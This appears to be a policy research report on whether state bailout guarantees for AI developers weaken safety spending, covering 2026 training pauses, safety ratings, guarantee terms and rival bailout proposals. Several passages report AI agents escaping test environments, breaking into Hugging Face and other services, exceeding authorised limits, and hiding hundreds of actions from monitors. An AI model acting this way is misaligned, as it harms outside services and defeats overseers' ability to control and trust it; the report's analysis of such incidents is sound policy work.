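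Testing time seems easier to measure, but the published comparisons are poor. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* compares more than six months of evaluation for GPT-4 in 2023 with less than a week for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The first figure comes from OpenAI and the second from people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, and the two may not cover the same activities. Automated tests can also do in a day what once took testers weeks. But automation alone doesn't easily explain a cut of more than 95%, and one tester complained to the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

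The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by about 30 governments, noted a lack of studies that directly examine safety investment, and no later study is known to have filled the gap. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes most risk management as still voluntary. It counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but these frameworks describe plans rather than budgets.

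### The costly decisions of 2026

Delays are the closest available measure of safety spending, because a company that stops training loses time regardless of how it describes the decision. By the summer of 2026, several developers' AI agents had escaped from test environments, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their work.

| Announced or reported | What stopped or slowed | Duration | Apparent trigger |
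|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's development of its Astra model | Release began on 3 September | Signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| 31 August | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Break-ins by its models during tests |
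| September | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported at the time | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's pause in August was only partial, as smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Anthropic also reassigned engineers as part of its response.

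OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. As a rough estimate, if a pause delays a model that would bring in $10 billion a year by two weeks, the company loses about $380 million in sales. It may also lose customers to rivals while expensive chips stand idle.

The new monitoring could cost more over time than the pause. OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring of its models' activity adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Every $1 billion spent running those models would therefore require about $200 million for monitoring, for as long as the rule lasts. The 20% applies only to monitored work, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6% either.

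The length of a pause is also a poor measure of how much safer the company became. OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). Three weeks after training resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

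#### What drove the decisions

Incidents and alarming test results came before every decision in the table, and no regulator is known to have ordered any of those decisions. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the Astra delay (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)), whereas it had delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the Astra slowdown, but the company can rewrite that framework. American law did not require a pause, although the prospect of lawsuits over the break-ins may have influenced managers.

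Staff may also have influenced them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, so this is second-hand. There is no public sign that customers demanded a pause.

Dangerous behaviour in tests does not explain well why OpenAI paused before Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet on 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI announced its pause four days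 later, and Anthropic reported a partial stop by the end of the month. The counts may mislead if the institute tested one model more than the other. But OpenAI had also caused the best-known public incident, so it had more to fear from lawsuits, investigations and the investors it hoped to attract in a share offering.

An accident rescue would weaken some of these motives much more than others. It could protect owners from lawsuits and a loss of funding, but it would not persuade a frightened researcher to stay or make it safe to resume training in an environment from which agents could escape. If staff and practical necessity drove the pauses, a guarantee might change less than the model in the earlier sections implies, because that model includes only the owners' losses.

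OpenAI gave up two weeks of training on important models while its closest rival was saying that no pause was needed. The most pessimistic models of the AI race would not predict this. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI may have expected Anthropic to face similar problems. The pauses also don't suggest that a shortage of money was limiting safety work, since Anthropic had ample cash. Gan infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company keeps chips for research instead of selling as much computing as customers would buy, so its safety work competes mainly with the development of stronger models.

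Companies' announcements are a biased sample of what they do. Developers have good reason to publicise delaying a model for safety, but will probably keep quiet about skipping a test. They also tailor their message to the audience. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up, but Mowshowitz thinks the company played down in the same document how much it would give up for safety.

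### Safety ratings and state backing

The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The scores use the American grade scale, on which 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

| Developer | Country | Score | Grade for safety framework | Notable link to its own government |
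|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | In a legal dispute with it |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | Has discussed a 5% public stake |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C | No public stake |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | No public stake |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | D- | City funds have invested |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | Denies US claims of military ties |
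| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | Parent launches military satellites |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | Grew out of a private hedge fund |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Public investment bank has invested |

Zhipu and Mistral, which have the clearest investment from domestic public funds, score an average of 0.61, compared with 1.47 for the other seven companies. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that state backing goes with weak safety, because the pattern reverses within China, where Zhipu scores 0.88 and the two other companies average 0.67. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so these scores can't separate the effect of public investment from that of being European or of something else about Mistral.

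Developers differ in size and age as well as backing. Mistral was founded in 2023 and has a tiny fraction of Google's money and staff. Its models are also less capable than the leading American ones, so it may have had less reason to build defences against catastrophic misuse. These differences do not excuse all of its shortcomings, since the reviewers also criticised its leaders for playing down the dangers of advanced AI and its models for weak results on safety tests.

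Regulation also makes it hard to isolate the effect of state backing, because the government that backs a company may impose strict rules on it. The company could then look safer because of the rules, even if the backing had made its managers careless. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese rules instead of their own efforts. Mistral is subject to the European Union's AI law and still came last, so regulation does not guarantee a good score.

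The index also rewards openness, because ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing and a company that does careful work in private will score badly on them. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies a self-report survey of 34 questions, mostly multiple-choice. An independent panel then judged the answers alongside public evidence. This is better than relying on the companies' word, but it still does not measure the money, staff or computing power that companies devote to safety.

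Comparing each company's grades over time could remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, but the changes so far have been small and hard to interpret. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek also fell (Future of Life Institute). Grades therefore fell among companies both with and without public investors. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's break-ins and pauses, so the grades don't reflect the most expensive safety decisions of the year.

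Developers' published safety frameworks were a poor guide to whether they would pause work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause dangerous work. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Yet within two months of the index's publication, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work.

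### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would follow the same developers before and after investors changed their expectations of a state rescue. It would need the date when those expectations changed, a market price that shows how much they changed, and a consistent measure of safety work.

The event's date matters most, because the event must not have its own effect on safety. Bessent's refusal of a liability shield in September 2026 is a bad choice because it followed the Hugging Face incident, which also led developers to spend more on security. A close election works better, for the same reason that regional elections helped Dam and Koetter study German banks. The American midterms in November changed who would have to approve a large rescue, and they would have taken place whatever developers did.

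Borrowing costs can show how far expectations moved. Lenders charge extra for the risk that a company will not repay them, and this extra interest is roughly

spread = h · (1 − g) · (1 − R)

Here h is the yearly chance that the company would default without help, g is the chance that the state protects lenders, and R is the share of their money that lenders would recover without a rescue. If h is 4% and R is 40%, a company with no chance of rescue pays an extra 2.4 percentage points of interest. If lenders come to think a rescue is 50% likely, this falls to 1.2 points. The price of a credit default swap, which pays out if a borrower defaults, gives much the same information.

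The spread would also fall to 1.2 points if good business news halved the chance of default. A researcher would therefore look at the hours around an official's statement, on days without important company news. If a developer's debt rises in value while its shares hardly move, investors probably expect the state to rescue the lenders but not the shareholders.

Business rescues and accident rescues should have opposite effects on safety, but a researcher cannot tell from prices alone which kind investors expect. The researcher would have to sort events by what officials said. The draft House resolution by Casar and Waters concerns market stress, so it should have changed expectations mainly about business rescues, if it changed them at all. A law that capped damages from AI accidents would mostly change expectations about accident rescues. A study that combined the two kinds of events might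 find no effect even if both effects were large.

Suppose investors come to expect the state to save one developer, and safety's share of its research computing falls from 6% to 5%. Over the same period, the share rises from 6% to 7% at a rival whose prospects of rescue have not changed. Comparing the two changes gives an estimate that the guarantee reduced the share by two percentage points. But evidence from banks suggests that a guarantee can also make rivals cut their safety spending. If that happened here, the comparison would understate the damage, because the rival would have spent even more on safety had nobody received a guarantee.

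The study would also need many observations. If testing time varies by about 20 days from one model to the next, and a guarantee shortens it by 10 days, a researcher would need about 63 releases with the guarantee and 63 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Five developers that each release four models a year would provide them in a little over six years. Similarities between one company's releases would make the study take longer, but learning the answer from accidents would take nearly 300 years.

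#### Which data exist

The dates of official statements are easy to collect. Alphabet and Meta have publicly traded shares and bonds, but a guarantee would change little for them because they are so unlikely to fail. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have traded publicly since January 2026. Anthropic's shares had no public market before its offering in November, according to its prospectus, so a study of its share price cannot include the 2025 argument over a federal backstop.

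Borrowing costs are harder to find for the developers that matter most, because much of the money behind OpenAI and Anthropic has come from share sales, private loans and leases, which rarely trade on an open market. A researcher could use their suppliers' debt instead. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt on Anthropic's equipment, so a state promise to rescue Anthropic should make lending to Broadcom safer, though only slightly, because Broadcom has many other customers.

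The largest gap is in the safety data. Release dates are public, but developers rarely say when they finished training a model, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they tested it. Planned release dates usually become known only through leaks or when a company announces a delay. Outsiders can estimate staff numbers from professional networking sites, though job titles are unreliable. Anthropic's one-week estimate is the closest thing to a record of computing used for safety, but a single week cannot show a change over time.

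The companies could supply the missing records without revealing how their models work. Independent auditors will assess the internal controls of the six AI and chip companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. The accord sets no minimum for safety computing, as Gan points out, but the auditors could record how each company divides its chips. If every developer repeated Anthropic's labelling exercise each month under shared definitions, researchers would have a usable series within about two years. Developers would need to start before any guarantee, because nobody can reliably label last year's computing after the people who ran it have moved on.

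## How the terms of a guarantee change its effect

A government that guarantees an AI developer's survival can decide what the owners keep after a rescue, who runs the company, what the company pays for the guarantee and which disasters it covers. These terms can reverse the guarantee's effect on safety. The table applies them to the company in the worked example, which is worth $100 billion and has a 40% chance of business failure. The "full package" is certain rescue from business failure and an 80% chance of rescue after an accident.

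| Terms | Safety spending | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $1.79bn | 1.7% |
| Full package, no conditions | $0.69bn | 5.0% |
| Certain rescue, but owners always lose everything | $1.79bn | 1.7% |
| Certain rescue, but owners keep half after business failure and nothing after an accident | $2.08bn | 1.3% |
| Certain business rescue, accidents excluded | $2.30bn | 1.0% |
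| Full package, with a fee that follows the risk | $3.95bn | 0.2% |
| Full package, only for a company that spends $3.91bn on safety | $3.91bn | 0.2% |

The last two rows assume that an accident would do $500 billion of harm to outsiders and that the state can measure risk and spending accurately.

### What the owners keep

If owners lose their shares in every rescue, they are no better off than if the company had closed, so the guarantee gives them no reason to neglect safety or to spend more on it. For a guarantee to encourage safety spending, the state has to leave the owners something when it rescues the company after a market panic, but nothing when it does so after an accident.

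American banking provides a test of harsher terms. Before July 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could take over a failing bank but not the financial group that owned it. The Dodd-Frank Act then created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the FDIC take over the whole group, impose losses on shareholders and creditors, and remove the managers responsible.

Ignatowski and Korte (2014), in *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?*, compared the banks most affected by this change with less affected banks. The more affected banks reduced their overall risk and shifted new lending towards safer loans, but the largest and most systemically important banks did not. Dodd-Frank tightened many other rules at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement. But the strictest of those rules applied to the largest banks, so their failure to respond suggests they did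 not believe the threat.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows that a government can enforce some terms in a crisis and waive others. The shareholders lost their investment and the chief executive lost his job. But the government guaranteed every deposit, although nearly 90% of the bank's deposits were above the legal insurance limit of $250,000, according to the Open Markets Institute. An AI developer's owners might likewise expect harsh treatment while its lenders and large customers expect protection.

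### Who stays in charge

Dismissing managers works best as a penalty for accidents. If a chief executive will also lose her job when the state rescues her company from business failure, she gains nothing from the guarantee and has as much reason as before to rush a model to release before the company runs out of cash. A government could therefore let managers stay if a general panic had ruined a well-run company.

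Founders may be hard to dismiss, as Huang's return to Nvidia showed. The Hindustan Times column's cynical lesson is that a technology boss who may need rescuing should make himself indispensable, for instance by basing huge deals on informal understandings and forbidding succession planning. At an AI developer, that would also leave important safety decisions dependent on one person.

A government could require a guaranteed developer to name successors and write down how the company would run without its founder. Large American banks already have to file "living wills", which are plans for their own orderly failure. The government could also withhold part of the executives' pay for several years and keep it if there was a serious accident, which would work even if the founder stayed. Casar's (2026) draft House resolution on AI bailouts calls for executives who took excessive risks to return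 their gains, and lists yachts and survival bunkers among the property that could be recovered.

### A fee that rises with the risk

For its first sixty years, the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, charged every bank the same rate, however risky the bank was. From 1993 it charged between 0.23% and 0.31% of deposits, depending on a bank's capital and its supervisors' rating. But once the insurance fund reached its target, the law largely stopped the FDIC from charging well-rated banks, and from 1996 to 2006 more than 90% of banks paid nothing.

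The FDIC's deposit insurance fund fell from $52 billion at the end of 2007 to a deficit of $21 billion two years later, and the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance. Premiums had been lowest while banks were taking on the risks that caused the crisis.

Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2003) found more encouraging results in a comparison of 56 countries. Deposit insurance led banks to shift risk onto the insurer, but less so where the scheme had safeguards such as risk-based premiums and limits on cover. The American record is therefore evidence mainly against fees that politicians allow to disappear in good years. Flood insurance had a similar problem. Congress voted in 2012 to bring premiums closer to the real risk, then reversed many of the increases in 2014 after homeowners protested.

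#### Trout's proposal for AI

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing would have to buy an indemnity from the government and pay a fee for each training run. Trout argues that governments already carry this risk because they cannot credibly refuse to help a vital industry or the victims of a disaster. Charging developers for it would at least make them consider the risk.

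Fees in earlier schemes were crude. For nuclear plants, the government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could reduce its fee only by designing a smaller plant. Trout wants the fee to depend more closely on the danger. A government agency would put a value on the harm from each kind of disaster. Once a year it would ask experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster was, and use their answers to set the fees until the next survey. A developer that had not taken part in the last survey could not train a new frontier model.

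Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which expert was right, so the scheme uses a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

score = ln(share who gave the answer / share predicted)

The predicted share is a form of average of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

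Suppose 30% of the experts say that the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 20% would. Those who gave that answer score ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The other 70% score about −0.13, because their answer was less common than predicted. An expert who thinks the danger is high will usually suppose that others have seen similar evidence, so she will expect her view to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly therefore gives her the best expected score, as long as she believes that most other experts are honest too.

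Developers have a reason to understate the danger, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout would make the payments for honest answers very large, or ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Ignoring them removes the developer's reason to understate its own risk, but gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals. Trout therefore wants independent experts to heavily outnumber developers. The government would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand.

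The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching rule called quadratic financing. If developers contribute amounts c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, its total funding is

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project that receives $100 million from one developer gets no public money. If four developers give $25 million each instead, the government adds $300 million. The rule directs public money to research that several companies find useful but that each might otherwise leave the others to fund. But it also rewards developers for backing one another's favourite projects, which a handful of companies could easily arrange.

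#### Can anyone price the risk?

Putting a dollar value on the worst disasters leads to absurd numbers. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. The fee for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing this would be $4.4 billion. At one in ten thousand, it would be $440 billion, which would stop the run. A government might reasonably want to stop it, but a ban would be simpler.

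Experts' forecasts also differ too much to help choose between such figures. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Prelec's rule can be used to reward both groups for honesty, but it doesn't help determine which is right.

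A fee can still work even if its level is badly wrong, as long as it falls when the developer becomes more careful. Suppose the experts understate the risk in the worked example by a factor of ten. Under the full package, the developer spends $1.95 billion on safety, still more than it would without a guarantee. If it pays a flat fee instead, it spends only $0.69 billion, even if the fee is very large.

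Trout's sample question, about how likely a disaster is for an AI trained on a given amount of computing, would lead to the same price for a careful developer and a careless one. To charge them differently, the experts would need to know how each company tests and guards its models. Trout expects developers to reveal what their private knowledge implies about risk without revealing their secrets, but independent experts without access to that knowledge cannot report what it implies.

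Smaller accidents are easier to price. In his later article on insurance, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, which would set a separate premium for each developer, inspect them and refuse to cover the worst ones. A government could rely on such an insurer to price losses on the scale of the NotPetya cyberattack, and regulate directly against anything close to extinction.

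### Excluding accidents

Of the simple guarantees in the model, a promise to rescue a company from business failure but not after an accident produces the best incentives. This holds only if the owners believe that accidents are excluded. Owners of a healthy company must be almost certain of it, because even a small chance of rescue after an accident outweighs what rescue from business failure offers them.

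Exclusions often lead to disputes about causes. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay because Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack and the policies excluded acts of war. An appeals court in New Jersey sided with Merck in 2023. A government deciding whether to rescue a developer might have only a weekend to resolve a similar dispute.

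An automatic rule would be quicker to apply. The state could refuse all aid for two years after any incident that a regulator classed as serious, whatever reason the company gave for running out of money. This would sometimes deny aid to a developer ruined by a market panic, and it would give every developer a strong reason to hide incidents. The rule would therefore need a heavy penalty for concealment, such as permanent loss of the guarantee.

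The exclusion would also have to cover what Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call covert bailouts. A government could keep its promise to pay nothing after an accident and still save the owners by limiting what victims could claim.

### Aid that depends on safety measures

A condition sets how much the developer must spend on safety, while a fee leaves that decision to the developer. The state can demand a lot because the guarantee is valuable to the owners. The company in the example is worth about $57 billion to them without a guarantee, after allowing for the chance of failure and the cost of safety. With the full package and $3.91 billion of required safety spending, it is worth about $96 billion. The owners would accept the guarantee even if the state required $40 billion of safety spending. If the company had only a 5% chance of business failure, they would refuse once the requirement reached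 about $8 billion.

American flood insurance works on this principle. Residents can buy federal cover only if their local government enforces building rules for flood-prone land. The agency that runs the programme says buildings that meet its standards suffer about 80% less damage a year than those that don't. Engineers know how high to raise a house, but nobody has an equally reliable standard for a frontier AI model, so a company could spend $3.91 billion on the wrong precautions.

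Companies may also satisfy the wording of a condition without reducing risk. The banks Duchin and Sosyura studied improved their official ratios while buying riskier assets, and Trout cites critics who found that some insurers encouraged box-ticking. To detect this, inspectors would need access to a developer's systems and the freedom to change their tests without warning.

When officials check a developer's compliance matters as much as the standard they apply. If they check only when the developer asks for rescue, they will be under great pressure to overlook failures. If the guarantee comes with cheap loans or computing power, officials can withdraw these smaller benefits years earlier, while the developer can still correct its behaviour.

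### Can a state refuse in advance?

All these terms depend on the government keeping to them. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why it often will not. Suppose a lender puts $10 billion into a project that turns out badly. Another $10 billion would produce $12 billion, and stopping would produce nothing. The first $10 billion is gone either way, so the lender does better by $2 billion if it pays again. It has then spent $20 billion to get back $12 billion, and would have refused at the start if it had known. Managers who expect the second payment can propose bad projects safely.

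A lender with little money is harder to exploit. To continue funding a project, it has to bring in a second lender and share the returns, so it has less reason to supervise the project closely. If weaker supervision reduces the second-stage return to $9 billion, nobody will invest another $10 billion, so managers have to take the threat of closure seriously.

A state has more money than any private lender, and it also counts jobs, pensions and military needs among the benefits of continuing to fund a developer. After an accident, ministers likewise compare only the cost of a rescue with the harm of losing the models, because the developer's earlier carelessness can't be undone.

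David Sacks's reason for ruling out a federal bailout in November 2025 partly answers this problem. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. If he is right, a second $10 billion buys the government very little, and refusing to spend it is the sensible choice even in a crisis.

Sacks's argument works best for a developer that fails alone, as it might after an accident of its own making, and works badly in a general panic. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows that a government can let one bank close because healthy banks can buy it, but will want to step in if many fail together. This gives banks a reason to make similar investments, so that if they fail, they fail together. AI developers already share many suppliers and lenders. A government may therefore find it easier to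 refuse a rescue after an accident than after a business failure, which is better for safety than the reverse. The exception is an accident so alarming that customers abandon every developer.

Some lenders evidently do not count on a rescue. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report that insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a cloud company that serves AI developers, cost 13.14% a year. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies about a 22% chance each year that CoreWeave would default without help. The chance they actually expected was probably lower, since sellers of such insurance also charge for bearing risk in a panic. CoreWeave is also easier to replace than a leading developer. Even so, investors confident of a bailout for the whole industry would not charge so much.

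### The rival proposals

| Proposal | After business failure | After an accident | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bailouts | No rescue | No rescue | Whatever bankruptcy leaves them |
| Nationalisation | The state keeps the organisation running | Not addressed | Little or nothing |
| Public equity fund | Neither promised nor ruled out | Neither promised nor ruled out | Their shares, alongside the public's |
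| Special bankruptcy procedure | The models and key staff are protected, the owners are not | The same | Nothing until creditors have their money |

#### No bailouts

Casar and Waters introduced their resolution on 29 October with 11 other House Democrats, and Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar one in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The title of the House draft mentions only stress in the AI market, but the first operative clause opposes "any measure to rescue insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms". Read literally, the clause also opposes rescuing a developer made insolvent by its own accident.

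The clause applies only to "insolvent" developers, so a Treasury that wanted to help a developer could call it illiquid and lend to it without contradicting the clause. A company is insolvent if it owes more than it owns, and illiquid if it is sound but short of cash. The Open Markets Institute warns that companies seeking bailouts routinely blur this distinction.

The institute argues that developers should be allowed to fail because ordinary bankruptcy suits them. Freezing a big bank's assets locks up other people's money, but a technology company holds no deposits. A developer's collapse would also directly eliminate few jobs. OpenAI employs about 4,000 people, while General Motors employed 242,000 in 2008. The institute would spend public money on workers, pensioners and small businesses rather than on rescuing developers.

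This proposal creates no moral hazard, but it does nothing for a developer that is cutting safety work because it is close to failure. The institute would refuse help even if an outside shock, such as a war or a crypto crash, caused the trouble, because it thinks the shock would only expose weaknesses the industry had created. Cordella and Levy Yeyati's theory most favours a rescue in this case. The disagreement is largely about whether the developers would have been sound without the shock.

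#### Nationalisation

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the companies' staff and products would still be valuable to the public if investors gave up on them. Under their proposal, research would move into national laboratories overseen by Congress, and local or regional bodies would run the computing like a water utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute.

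Under Schneier and Sanders's proposal, owners would have about as much to lose as in an ordinary bankruptcy. The main gain for safety would come once the laboratories were public, because they could share research and would have less reason to race. But the proposal would also cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. That could drive away safety and security staff, because the remaining private developers could pay them more.

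#### Public equity funds

A public stake may lead lenders to expect a rescue, as the Townhall opinion column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) also argues. The fund would then act as a guarantee without any of the terms above.

Congress could reduce this risk by forbidding the fund to lend to a developer or buy new shares in it, so that the fund would lose its stake in a bankruptcy like any other shareholder. Spreading the fund across the whole stock market would also help, since one developer's collapse would then hardly affect the public's dividend. Neither rule would stop another part of government from rescuing the developer, and regulators would still have a conflict of interest.

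#### A bankruptcy that protects the models

Ordinary bankruptcy usually leaves the existing managers in charge while the company reorganises, but it does not ensure that anyone keeps guarding a dangerous model. A special procedure could appoint an administrator on the first day, with the power to keep the security and safety staff, restrict or shut down services and refuse unsuitable buyers. If those teams had 500 people who cost $1 million a year each, keeping them for six months would cost $250 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a rescue.

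Britain has a comparable procedure for energy suppliers. When Bulb collapsed in November 2021, an administrator ran it with government money until Octopus Energy took over its roughly 1.5 million customers in December 2022. Customers kept their gas and electricity even though the company had failed.

For AI, such a law would need rules on who may buy failed developers. The Open Markets Institute wants to stop the technology giants from acquiring them cheaply, and a government would probably exclude many foreign bidders. That could leave the state as the only buyer. The law should also make any buyer accept liability for injuries the old models cause after the sale, as the new GM did for later accidents in cars the old company had built.

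Under the procedure, owners have as much to lose in an accident as they would without a guarantee. Ministers can also refuse a rescue more easily, because refusing no longer endangers the models. The procedure does not make the owners' future more secure. A government that also wanted that benefit could offer emergency loans during a market-wide panic, but only to developers that had passed their safety inspections before it began.
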